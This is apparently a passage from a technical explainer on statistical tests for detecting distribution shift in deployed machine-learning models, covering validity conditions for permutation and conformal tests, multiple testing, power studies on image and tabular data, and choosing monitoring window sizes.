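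The held-out prompts serve the same purpose as a domain classifier's held-out inputs. A proposed difference counts only if it also helps identify which model wrote new answers.

With 135 groups of prompts, and so 135 tests, some descriptions would pass by chance. Pope and colleagues use the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which limits the expected share of discoveries that are false, here to 5%. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × i/m, where i is its position. That p-value and all smaller ones count as discoveries. For five p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. Only the first would pass under Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg is less strict because it allows a few false discoveries in a long list, which is reasonable when a person will read the list and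 follow it up.

Pope and colleagues first tested whether the method could recover planted differences. They instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personality traits and compared it with the same model without the instruction. In every run, at least one description matched the planted trait, even though the researchers had excluded the prompts about that trait. On average, 65% of the prompt groups produced a matching description.

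They then examined three real modifications. Training a Llama model on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 produced the most differences, with 108 of 135 descriptions validated on prompts about personality and values. When ten facts were edited in a different model, about 41 of 135 descriptions were validated. The edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the USSR, and one of the edited facts concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania. A conventional test of the edited model's yes-or-no answers showed almost no change.

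The third modification made a model forget the Harry Potter books. None of the 135 descriptions passed on the personality prompts, but about 10 of 50 passed on text-completion prompts, many of them about real people. The modified model gave vaguer and less accurate answers to the completion prompts. Pope and colleagues interpret the zero on the personality prompts as evidence that their method does not produce false differences. This result is encouraging, but it does not measure the false-alarm rate, because the two models did differ. Measuring that rate would require comparing a model with itself.

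A validated description may also be partly wrong. It often combines several traits, and the test shows only that the description as a whole helps to tell the models apart, which may be due to just one of those traits.

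## What keeps the false-alarm rate at its stated level, and what breaks it?

A test at the 0.05 level raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, but only under certain conditions. For a single permutation test they are:

- The reference sample contains none of the model's training cases.
- The analyst chose the representation, kernel and threshold without looking at the data under test, or repeats the choice in every shuffle.
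- The units that the analyst shuffles are exchangeable under the null hypothesis.
- The analyst runs one test, or corrects for running several.

When one of these conditions fails, the false-alarm rate can climb close to 100%, and the analyst cannot tell from the p-value. Coarse data can instead push the rate below 5% and reduce power. Even when every condition holds, 5% is an average over possible reference samples, so the rate for the analyst's one sample can be higher or lower.

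### Training data as the reference

A model usually fits its training cases more closely than new ones, so using training cases as the reference sample can cause false alarms. For example, a classifier's confidence might exceed 95% for 90% of its training cases but for only 85% of new cases from the same distribution. If an analyst compares these proportions at the 5% level, using 1,000 training cases and 200 new ones, the test will raise an alarm about 54% of the time, although nothing has shifted. With 1,000 new cases, it will raise one about 92% of the time. More data makes the problem worse because the two sets of outputs really do differ. Adjusting the p-value can't fix this, so the analyst has to replace the training cases with held-out ones.

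Rabanser and colleagues therefore learned their compressed representations on training images but ran the tests on held-out validation and test images. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020), which monitors a digit classifier's confidence, takes the same precaution. Its batches without drift contain digits from the classes the classifier was trained on, but no training images.

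The scoring rule must also stay fixed while it scores the reference and new cases. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) warn that several detectors in PyOD, a popular software library, do not keep this rule fixed after training. Their p-values are not valid, even with a held-out reference sample.

Holding out data leaves less for training. When data are scarce, an analyst can divide the cases into ten parts, train on nine and score the tenth, then rotate until every case has a score from a model that wasn't trained on it. This yields more reference scores, but the false-alarm guarantee becomes approximate.

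### Choosing the test on the data it tests

Suppose an analyst computes a standardised gap between source and target for each of 20 independent features, picks the feature with the largest gap and runs an ordinary one-sided test on it at the 5% level. If nothing has shifted, the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, the same as for running all 20 tests without a correction. This mistake is usually called "double dipping" or "data snooping" (*Rank-transformed subsampling*, 2023).

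Learning a statistic risks more false alarms than picking one from a short list. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (Kübler, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) considers tests that combine several normally distributed statistics with learned weights. If the weights can take any value, the best combination of d statistics follows a chi distribution with d degrees of freedom under the null. From this distribution, we can calculate how often an analyst who ignores that the weights were learned would raise a false alarm.

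| Choice made on the tested data | False-alarm rate with the usual threshold of 1.645 | Threshold that would give 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1.645 |
| Largest of 6 independent statistics | 26% | 2.39 |
| Largest of 20 independent statistics | 64% | 2.80 |
| Best weighted combination of 6 statistics | 84% | 3.55 |

The overall false-alarm rate is the sum, over every statistic i that could be chosen, of the probability of choosing i times the probability that i exceeds its threshold given that it was chosen. Choosing a statistic because it is large raises the second probability above 5%. Choosing it on one part of the data and testing on the other, as the learned tests do, brings that probability back to 5%. The same applies to a confidence cut-off chosen because it gives the widest gap between source and target.

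A test can also reuse data in less obvious ways. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* (2025) tests whether an AI agent's answers have changed between two dates. It first places the answers in an embedding, a map in which similar answers lie close together. When the embedding depended on the same answers that the test shuffled, the false-alarm rate was between 5% and 10%. Building the embedding from half of the answers and shuffling only the other half restored the stated level but modestly reduced power.

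The analyst can instead keep all the data and repeat the selection inside every shuffle. In the example with 20 features, the analyst recomputes all 20 gaps after each shuffle, records the largest, and compares the largest gap in the real data with these recorded values. *Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error* (2026) states that, for a kernel test of independence, selecting the kernel on a separate split or repeating the selection in every shuffle is valid, but selecting it on the full data and then keeping it fixed across shuffles is not.

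For domain classifiers, the two valid procedures test slightly different things. Shuffling only the held-out cases tests whether one trained classifier beats chance, while retraining after every shuffle tests whether any classifier can learn to. Kim and colleagues considered retraining closer to the null hypothesis of equal distributions, but expected the results to differ little.

A third repair adjusts the threshold to account for the selection. Suppose the analyst picks the largest of several independent statistics and the runner-up is 1.5. The winner had to exceed 1.5 to be chosen, so the test should compare it only with the part of the null distribution above 1.5. This raises the 5% threshold from 1.645 to 2.71, or to 1.96 if the runner-up is 0. Kübler and colleagues extended this idea to weighted combinations, and in their main experiments the corrected test did at least as well as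 every data split they tried. That test requires jointly normal statistics, which excludes the standard MMD estimate. For choosing from a short list, selecting on 10% of the data and testing on the rest sometimes worked better than the correction.

### Observations that depend on one another

The hospital's test treated its 200 new cases as independent. Suppose they are five scans from each of 40 patients, the 1,000 reference cases are five scans from each of 200 patients, and the flags on two scans of one patient have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of a flag rate is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.8 = 4.2 times what the formula assumes, so the 200 new scans give as much information about the flag rate as about 48 independent ones.

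With the usual threshold, the false-alarm rate is about 34%. After correction, the z-value in the hospital example drops from 2.48 to 1.21 and the p-value rises from 0.013 to about 0.23, so the alarm disappears. The problem is worse for video. If the correlation between neighbouring frames is 0.9 and is multiplied by 0.9 for each further frame, 200 consecutive frames estimate an average about as precisely as 10 independent ones.

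Shuffling single rows does not help because it scatters each patient's scans across both groups, which makes the shuffled gaps smaller than the gaps between two real groups of patients. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton, 2014) measured the effect on an MMD test at the 0.05 level. Some of the samples came from a Gibbs sampler, which produces each draw from the previous one, and others were artificial sounds that change slowly. The two samples in each comparison had the same distribution, so every rejection was a false alarm.

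| Samples compared | Shuffling single rows | Wild bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws with independent draws | 4% | 1–7% |
| Independent draws with a Gibbs chain | 53% | 5–11% |
| Two Gibbs chains | 68% | 6–11% |
| Two slowly varying sounds | 97–99.5% | 11–15% |

The simplest remedy is to shuffle whole blocks, so the hospital would keep each patient's five scans together and choose at random which 40 of the 240 patients count as new. If the patients are exchangeable, the permutation argument applies to them as it did to single cases, and the false-alarm rate is again at most 5%. If the same patients appear before and after deployment, the analyst can instead swap the "before" and "after" labels at random within each patient.

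A continuous stream has no natural blocks, so the analyst cuts it into stretches longer than the dependence lasts. The guarantee is only approximate, because the end of one block still resembles the start of the next. Longer blocks reduce this problem but leave fewer units to shuffle. When whole recordings are shuffled, four reference recordings and two new ones allow only 15 ways to choose which two are new. The smallest possible p-value is 1/15, or 0.067, so the test can never reject at the 0.05 level, however many frames each recording contains. With one recording on each side, the data provide no way to distinguish a shift from the ordinary difference between two recordings.

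The *wild bootstrap* of Chwialkowski and colleagues keeps the stream intact and multiplies each observation's contribution to the MMD by a random weight. The weights change slowly along the stream, so neighbouring observations get similar weights and the recomputed statistics preserve the dependence. At the setting in the table, the weights of neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.95, and the weights of observations 100 steps apart are almost uncorrelated. The method assumes that the stream's behaviour is stable over time and that the dependence fades quickly enough. Its false-alarm rate approaches 5% only as the sample grows, and for the sounds it was still 11% with 900 and 600 observations.

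Other work on time series also finds that simple shuffling fails and that the repairs are only approximate. In *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions with Random Processes* (2016), the false-alarm rate from simple shuffling rose steeply as the dependence grew, while the wild bootstrap kept it near its stated level. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) shows how to rescale a permutation statistic for dependent data, but this guarantee also holds only in the limit of large samples.

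### Several tests at one time

An analyst who tests 100 patient subgroups at the 0.05 level should expect about five false alarms if nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction limits the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false.

Suppose 10 of the 100 subgroups have changed, and each of those 10 has an expected z-value of 3. With independent one-sided tests, the results are roughly as follows.

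| Rule | Changed subgroups found, out of 10 | False alarms among the other 90 | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each test at 0.05 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 99% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 6.1 | 0.3 | about 25% |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 3.9 | 0.05 | 4% |

Bonferroni suits a hospital that would withdraw the model after any single alarm, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits one that passes the alarms to a clinician to investigate. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the false discovery rate as the share of investigation effort that is wasted, but this is an expected share, so any one list of alarms may contain a higher proportion of false ones.

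The false discovery rate and the family-wise error rate are equal when no subgroup has changed. Every alarm is then false, so the share of alarms that are false is 100% if there is any alarm and zero if there is none. The average of that share is the probability of at least one alarm. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% is therefore a valid 5% test of the claim that no subgroup has changed.

The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg, unlike Bonferroni's, requires the p-values to be independent or positively dependent (loosely, a high value of one makes high values of the others more likely). P-values from overlapping subgroups may or may not meet this condition. Neither correction covers tests repeated over time, which need separate methods.

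### Ties and coarse outputs

Many standard p-value formulas assume that no two observations are equal, so they can make a test far stricter than intended when applied to coarse data. If the hospital ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on its yes-or-no flags, the statistic would be the gap between the two flag rates. The standard critical value for 1,000 and 200 cases is 0.105, but it is meant for the largest gap over a whole curve. Flags give only one gap, which exceeds 0.105 by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The test's power against a rise from 10% to 16% is about 5%, compared with 67.5% for the z-test. A permutation test on the same gap avoids this loss of power because the shuffled data contain the same ties as the real data.

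A permutation or conformal p-value can still be conservative when it can take only a few values. With n reference scores, a conformal p-value is a multiple of 1/(n + 1). With 10 reference cases, it is never below 1/11, so a test at the 0.05 level never rejects. With 30 cases, the actual false-alarm rate at that level is 1/31, or 3.2%. Ties have the same effect. In the hospital example, every flagged case has a p-value of 0.10, so a test of single cases at the 0.05 level has a false-alarm rate of zero.

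Breaking ties at random brings the false-alarm rate back to 5%. A flagged case then gets a p-value drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.10, so it counts as an outlier about half of the time. The guarantee is exact, but cases with the same score can get different results, so a finer score such as the classifier's probability is a better solution.

Very unequal classes cause a similar problem. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt found that when the rarer class made up less than 0.7% of the data, the p-values of a test on predicted probabilities were strongly skewed towards 1 even without a shift. They recommend recalibrating the test with 100 random splits of the source data, both for this problem and for samples of 10 to 100 cases, where p-values can take only a few values. The recalibration is imprecise. If the splits were independent, a threshold at the fifth-smallest p-value would have a real false-alarm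 rate anywhere from about 2% to 9%, but they are not independent because they come from one dataset.

### What the 5% averages over

The 5% false-alarm rate of a permutation test is an average over random draws of both the reference sample and the target data. In practice, analysts usually collect one reference sample and use it for months. The false-alarm rate with that sample may be higher or lower than 5%, and it stays that way until they replace the sample.

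Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, call the usual guarantee *marginal* validity, and the stronger one, for the reference sample in hand, *calibration-conditional* validity. They use an exact result for the gap between the two. Suppose a test compares single new cases with n reference cases at level α, and the scores have no ties. Given the reference sample, the false-alarm rate is itself a random number with the distribution

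Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

With 99 reference cases and α = 0.05, ℓ is 5. A new case raises an alarm if its score is more extreme than the fifth most extreme reference score. The false-alarm rate is the share of the source distribution beyond that score, so it depends on which reference cases were drawn.

| Reference cases | Average false-alarm rate | Range for the middle 90% of reference samples | Chance that the rate exceeds 6% |
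|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5% | 2.0% to 9.0% | 29% |
| 999 | 5% | 3.9% to 6.2% | 8% |
| 9,999 | 5% | 4.6% to 5.4% | below 0.01% |

Quadrupling the reference sample roughly halves the spread in the real false-alarm rate. Stricter thresholds need larger samples because fewer reference scores determine the cut-off. Bates and colleagues note that even with 1,600 reference cases, the real rate of a test set at 0.01 can easily exceed 0.015.

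Batch tests have the same weakness. Suppose the hospital's true flag rate stays at 10%. If the 1,000 reference cases happen to have a flag rate of exactly 10%, about 3% of 200-case batches cause false alarms. If the reference rate is two standard errors too high, at 11.9%, about 10% of batches do.

The shared reference sample causes more trouble when an analyst calculates a conformal p-value for each new case and combines them into one test of the batch. If the reference sample happens to contain too few extreme scores, all the new p-values are too small together. Fisher's method, which assumes independence, treats them as separate pieces of evidence. Bates and colleagues proved that with large samples its false-alarm rate at the 0.05 level approaches

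1 − Φ(1.645/√(1 + γ)),

where γ is the number of new cases divided by the number of reference cases. With 200 new cases and 1,000 reference cases, this is 6.7%. With three times as many new cases as reference cases, it is 20.5%, and for the unluckiest tenth of reference samples it is at least 71.7%. To correct the average rate, the analyst can divide the statistic's excess over its expected value by √(1 + γ) before comparing it with the usual threshold. Benjamini–Hochberg needs no such correction, because Bates and colleagues proved that p-values with a shared reference sample are positively dependent.

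Bates and colleagues protect an analyst who has only one reference sample by raising each p-value by an amount that depends on the sample's size n and a chosen failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the reference sample, the adjusted p-values are valid at every threshold at once. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, one version of the method raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046.

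The extra protection reduces power, sometimes severely. On credit card data with a target false discovery rate of 20%, the ordinary p-values detected 68% of the frauds on average, but the false discovery rate was at least 22.8% in the worst tenth of data splits. The adjusted p-values lowered that figure to 20.2% but detected 61% of the frauds. On handwritten digits, the same adjustment cut the share of outliers detected from 42% to 10%.

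## How much shift can a test detect, and with how many samples?

A test that keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% can still miss most real shifts. For images or text, no formula gives the power against every shift, so researchers create shifts on purpose and measure how often the test detects them.

### Ten kinds of shift in two image collections

Rabanser and colleagues set the pattern for such experiments in *Failing Loudly*. They used the digits of MNIST, with 784 pixel values each, and the photographs of CIFAR-10, with 3,072. For each collection, they kept 10,000 held-out images as source data and altered another 10,000 in ten ways:

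- random noise at three strengths, with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100
- rotation, sideways movement and zoom, also at three strengths
- adversarial changes, which are small alterations calculated to make a classifier err
- a "knock-out" that removes images of one class
- two combinations, one of medium image changes with a knock-out and one of medium image changes with a target made up of a single class

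Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The researchers drew between 10 and 10,000 target images, ran every test at an alpha of 0.05 and repeated the procedure on five random splits of the data. For some of the tests, the table gives the share of shifts detected.

| Test | 10 target images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's softmax outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
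| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Chi-squared test on predicted classes | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on 32 features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |

The softmax tests did best overall, although most of the ten shifts violate the label-shift assumption behind them. Rounding the same outputs to predicted classes more than halved the number of detections at 100 images. The domain classifier was weak with small samples because half of the data went to training, but it caught up as the samples grew. Separate KS tests with a Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD, which surprised Rabanser and colleagues.

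### What the averages hide

Each percentage is an average over different shifts, so it doesn't measure a test's power against any particular shift. For example, the softmax tests' 70% at 1,000 images is the mean of ten rates ranging from 10% to 100%, eight of which are shown below.

| Shift | 100 target images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium noise | 13% | 23% | 37% |
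| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Weak image changes | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Strong image changes | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Adversarial changes | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Knock-out of one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Single class with medium image changes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average depends on which shifts the researchers included. Without weak and medium noise, the test's average at 1,000 images would have been 83% instead of 70%. Each row averages over two image collections and three proportions of affected images, and is based on only 30 runs. The test raised an alarm for weak noise in 3 of its 30 runs, when one or two alarms would be expected with no shift.

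Large samples can also reveal differences that hardly anyone would notice. MNIST's official training and test images should have the same distribution, yet the tests rejected the null hypothesis that they do. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a KS test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### Whether the rates carry over to other data

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reran the experiment for KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections and MMD, and came within 3 to 5.3 percentage points of the published rates on average. They did not rerun the softmax tests or the domain classifier, so the rates for those tests still come only from the original five splits.

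The same researchers then tried the tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. They gave each row an artificial yes-or-no label and changed the labeling rule partway through the table. Each test compared successive stretches of the table with a fixed reference sample. When the change flipped 5% to 10% of the labels, an MMD test with random Fourier features flagged 80.4% of the affected stretches and 3.2% of the others. When it flipped at most 0.57%, no test reliably told affected stretches from unaffected ones.

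A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation, because the MMD test compared about 2.75 million rows at a time with 100,000 reference rows. One stretch of unaltered data differed far more from the reference than the rest did, so the researchers set the alarm threshold at about 15 times the average value for unaltered data. Ordinary variation like this limits how small a shift a monitor can detect, and collecting more rows does not remove that limit.

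*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) measured detection on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a threshold that would falsely flag 5% of unshifted windows. With a ResNet50 network, KS tests on softmax outputs detected 33% of shifted windows of 10 images, 71% of windows of 100 and 99% of windows of 1,000. These rates are higher than those in *Failing Loudly*, but the two papers tested different shifts.

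Bar-Shalom and colleagues also built a detector that stores ten confidence thresholds, each chosen so that a known share of source images exceeds it. The detector raises an alarm when too few images in a window exceed the thresholds. It detected 83% of shifted windows of 50 images, compared with 73% for the softmax tests. With 10 images it detected 16%, compared with 33% for the softmax tests, although its AUC was higher (0.78 against 0.61). A detector can therefore rank shifted and unshifted windows better overall and still have less power at the false-alarm rate an analyst would use.

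The best method also depends on the data. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt compared detectors on 21 tabular datasets, with 10 to 2,000 samples and ten types of shift. A random-forest domain classifier was among the best single detectors on these datasets, whereas the neural-network version trailed on images. No detector was best for every type of shift. The most accurate method overall combined KS tests on the features with KS tests on the model's predictions.

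Almansour and Tonguz found that the Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distribution curves, reliably detected shift in aerial photographs with only 16 images. A detector based on the Hellinger distance needed larger windows, and each detector's results varied with the network and the target dataset. The study counted alarms only on shifted windows, so some of the apparent power at 16 images could come from a high false-alarm rate.

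### The cost of extra dimensions

Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) explain in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that kernel tests lose power as the number of dimensions d grows, because MMD² itself gets smaller and so becomes harder to distinguish from zero. Many people had believed that these tests work well in high dimensions, because the error in estimating MMD² shrinks as 1/√n whatever the value of d.

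Their example has two normal distributions with independent coordinates and a standard deviation of 1, whose means differ by 1 in the first coordinate only. The KL divergence is 1/2 for any number of dimensions d, so by that measure the size of the shift is constant. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth near the median heuristic, MMD² is about 1/(e(d + 2)), which is 0.03 for 10 dimensions and 0.0004 for 1,000. The random variation of the estimate also shrinks, but more slowly, as 1/√d. If the bandwidth is too small, MMD² falls exponentially as d grows.

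Earlier simulations suggested that dimension hardly matters, because some of them moved the mean by 1 in every coordinate. This makes the KL divergence grow with the dimension d, and a larger divergence makes a shift easier to detect. Power can rise, fall or stay the same as dimension increases, depending on how the shift grows, so Reddi and colleagues recommend holding the divergence constant.

The follow-up by Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, gives a formula for the power. Suppose that there are n samples from each side, that all coordinates are independent with equal variance, and that the means differ by Ψ standard deviations in total. For large d, the power at the 0.05 level is about

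Φ((nΨ² − 1.645√(8d)) / √(8d + 8nΨ²)).

The term 8d is the noise from the coordinates, including those that have not shifted. Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation (Ψ = 0.5) with 80% power requires the following sample sizes.

| Dimensions | Samples needed from each side |
|---|---|
| 32 (the compressed images in *Failing Loudly*) | about 190 |
| 784 (MNIST) | about 820 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | about 1,590 |

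An analyst who knew in advance which way the mean would shift could test only that direction and would need about 50 samples, whatever the dimension. Ramdas and colleagues proved that no test improves on the formula when the direction is unknown and the data are normal with independent coordinates. An MMD test with a wide enough bandwidth reaches the same power as tests designed only for differences in means. Not knowing the direction therefore makes the required sample size grow with √d, whichever statistic is used.

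Compressing the data reduces the number of samples needed only if the compression preserves the shift. A random projection from 3,072 dimensions to 32 keeps on average about 1% of the squared shift. In the example, the analyst would then need about 18,000 samples, compared with 1,590 without compression. Pullu and colleagues' results for noisy images are consistent with this. Even when every image was noisy, the KS test on random projections usually missed the noise with 1,000 images, while the KS test on raw pixels usually detected it with 50.

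If a shift moves every coordinate by the same small amount, Ψ² grows with d, and the number of samples needed to detect it falls as dimensions are added.

### No test is sensitive to everything

Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that every test has high power against only a limited number of unrelated kinds of change in a distribution, where a higher average is one kind and a wider spread is another. The limits for high-dimensional data are one case of this result.

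The result measures a shift by a number K, defined so that the best one-sided test for that direction alone has power Φ(K − 1.645) at the 0.05 level. A K of 2.49 gives that specialised test 80% power. For any test and any set of unrelated directions with shifts of size K,

Σ (power − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1),

where the sum runs over the directions. For K = 2.49 and α = 0.05, the right side is about 23. A test can therefore reach 80% power in at most about 40 directions, since each uses up 0.75², or 0.56, of the total. A test that spread its power evenly over 3,072 directions would have at most 14% in each.

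Janssen compared a single sample with a known distribution, but the two-sample problem takes the same form in large samples. The bound applies at every sample size if the shifts shrink in proportion to 1/√n. More data lets a test detect smaller shifts, but at each new scale it still has good power in only a few directions. Janssen's result is milder than that of Shah and Peters, under which a test of p(y ∣ x) may have no useful power, because a test such as MMD with a characteristic kernel will detect any fixed difference once the sample is large enough.

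Janssen's *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* shows that even the best attainable power becomes flat as the number of directions grows.

The choice of test statistic determines which shifts a test is most likely to detect. Janssen advises analysts to learn which shifts the tests in their software detect best. The two-sided KS test, for example, is most sensitive to changes in the median.

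Adversarial images, which are designed to change a classifier's decision while barely changing the pixels, illustrate how the choice of representation can affect detection. With 1,000 images, the softmax tests in *Failing Loudly* detected 83% of the adversarial shifts. In the reproduction by Pullu and colleagues, KS tests on CIFAR-10 pixels and on random projections of them detected none, and MMD detected 7%.

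### Shifts in a small subgroup

If only a fraction ε of the target cases has changed, any average over the whole batch moves by ε times the change within those cases, while the random variation stays about the same. The sample size needed to detect the shift therefore grows roughly as 1/ε².

In the hospital example, detecting a rise in the flag rate from 10% to 16% with 80% power takes about 490 cases from each side. If the rise occurs in a single ward with a tenth of the patients, the overall rate goes from 10% to only 10.6%, and the same test needs about 40,300 cases from each side.

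Testing each ward separately requires far fewer samples. With ten equal wards and a Bonferroni correction, each ward needs about 835 cases from each side, or 8,350 per side across all wards. This works only if the analyst has guessed the right grouping. A shift among patients over 80 who are scattered across all ten wards would still be diluted.

The image experiments follow the same pattern. When Pullu and colleagues added noise to every image, the median p-value of the KS test on raw pixels fell below 0.05 from 50 images onward. With noise in half of the images, it took 200, which matches the 1/ε² rule. With noise in a tenth of the images, the rule predicts 5,000, and the p-value fell below 0.05 at 10,000, the next size tested after 1,000. In *Failing Loudly*, the softmax tests with 1,000 images detected 84% of the shifts that affected all images and 54% of those that affected a tenth.

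Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit such cases better, but this depends on how unusual the changed inputs are. If a faulty camera makes 1% of the images completely black, and no source image is black, a batch of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one black image, which is enough to reveal the fault. Outlier detection would not help with the ward, since flagged patients are not outliers.

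### The fewest samples that any test needs

Suppose each observation falls into one of k categories, as a predicted class does. The ℓ₁ distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their category probabilities. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, considered tests that must distinguish equal distributions from any pair at least ε apart. They proved that the number of samples needed is, up to a constant factor,

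max(k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), k^(1/2)/ε²).

For a classifier with 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1, the two terms are 100/0.0464 ≈ 2,150 and 31.6/0.01 ≈ 3,160, so the second term dominates. Halving ε to 0.05 quadruples it to about 12,600. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the larger term is about 316. Because the constant is unknown, these numbers are useful for comparing problems but not as actual sample sizes.

Calculating the sample size for a specific test gives the constant in the formula. Suppose the source has 1,000 equally common classes, and in the target half of them become 10% more common and half 10% less common, an ℓ₁ distance of 0.1. A chi-squared test at the 0.05 level then needs about 23,000 samples from each distribution for 80% power. With 10 classes and the same pattern, it needs about 3,100. Going from 10 to 1,000 classes multiplies the required sample size by about 7, compared with 10 in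 the formula.

*Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) shows how the required number of samples grows as the allowed error probability shrinks. In the case with 1,000 classes, lowering the probability of each type of error from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the number of samples by only about 1.5. These bounds apply to tests that distinguish exact equality from a sizeable gap. A test that must also accept small differences as harmless needs many more samples.

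The formula also implies that no test on raw images is guaranteed to detect every shift with ε = 0.1. A small colour photograph can take at least 2³⁰⁷² values, so k^(2/3) has over 600 digits. Tests can still work on images because real shifts tend to affect features that someone thought to measure or that a model learned.

### Choosing a window size

Before monitoring starts, an analyst can estimate how many new cases each test will need. The procedure builds on the kind of simulation that Koch and colleagues ran on retinal photographs, for which Reddi and colleagues set out a general recipe:

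1. Decide on the smallest shift that matters, for a practical reason.
2. Create that shift in labelled held-out data, for example by resampling cases or by blurring images.
3. Draw a window of n cases from the shifted data and run the complete test, with the same representation, reference sample and threshold as in use. Repeat this 1,000 times to estimate the power, and do the same without the shift to check the false-alarm rate.
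4. Increase n until the power reaches the desired level, often 80%.

Suppose the hospital using the earlier classifier, which flags 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, would have to hire staff if the disease rate rose from 10% to 15%. The analyst simulates this rise by drawing windows in which 15% of the held-out cases are sick. The flag rate then rises from 26% to 29%, a gap of 0.03.

For a simple comparison of two rates, a formula gives a first guess. With m reference cases, 80% power requires the gap to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, where 0.84 is the point below which 80% of the normal curve lies. With m = 10,000, this means

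n ≈ (0.29 × 0.71) / ((0.03/2.80)² − (0.26 × 0.74)/10,000) ≈ 2,150.

With only 1,000 reference cases, the denominator is negative, so no window would be long enough. For a test this simple, the normal curve also gives the alarm rates the simulation should approach.

| New cases in the window | Probability of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 200 | 17% |
| 500 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 54% |
| 2,000 | 79% |
| 2,100 | 80% |
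| 5,000 | 97% |

The analyst can read off a window of about 2,100 cases. The power estimate needs many repetitions to be precise. An estimated power of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 repetitions, but 18 points with five.

A hospital that sees 200 new cases a week would need more than ten weeks to fill this window. With a weekly window of 200 cases, the test reaches 80% power only when the disease rate climbs to about 25%. If the hospital needs to detect a smaller rise, it can try a statistic that carries more information per patient, such as the classifier's probabilities, and rerun the simulation.

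A simulation estimates power only for the shift the analyst created, so it is worth repeating with several plausible shifts, including one confined to a single ward or scanner. A window long enough to detect a change in all patients may be far too short to detect a change in a few.

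## What happens when a monitor tests again and again?

A window-size calculation gives the error rates of a single test, but a deployed monitor repeats its test every day or every week, and each test can raise a false alarm. Suppose a monitor runs thirty independent daily tests at the 0.05 level and nothing has shifted. The chance of at least one false alarm in the month is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The first false alarm comes after 20 days on average, and over a year one is practically certain.

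Tests that share a reference sample are not independent, but this only slightly lowers the chance of at least one false alarm. If a monitor compares one new case a day with the same 99 reference scores, the chance of a false alarm within thirty days is 74%.

Some analysts test all the data collected so far instead of each day's batch. Successive tests then share data, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly. It still approaches 100% as testing continues, because random variation eventually carries the standardised average past any fixed threshold. A two-sided 5% test of an average, repeated after each equal batch, has about a 19% chance of raising at least one false alarm within ten batches and about a 37% chance within 100.

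Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated this mistake in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They drew yes-or-no values with a true rate of 60% and used the normal approximation to compute a lower confidence bound on the rate, allowing a 10% chance of error, meaning that the bound exceeded 60%. When they checked the bound once, at a sample size chosen in advance, the error rate stayed near 10%. When they recomputed it as data arrived, up to 1,000 values, the share of streams with at least one error quickly rose above 10%. A bound built with a betting method stayed within the 10% limit in both cases.

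### Why a Bonferroni correction over time wastes power

A Bonferroni correction limits false alarms by dividing alpha among the tests. If the hospital plans 52 weekly tests, it runs each one at 0.05/52, or about 0.001. Each test's power to detect a rise in the flag rate from 10% to 16% then drops from 67.5% to about 23%.

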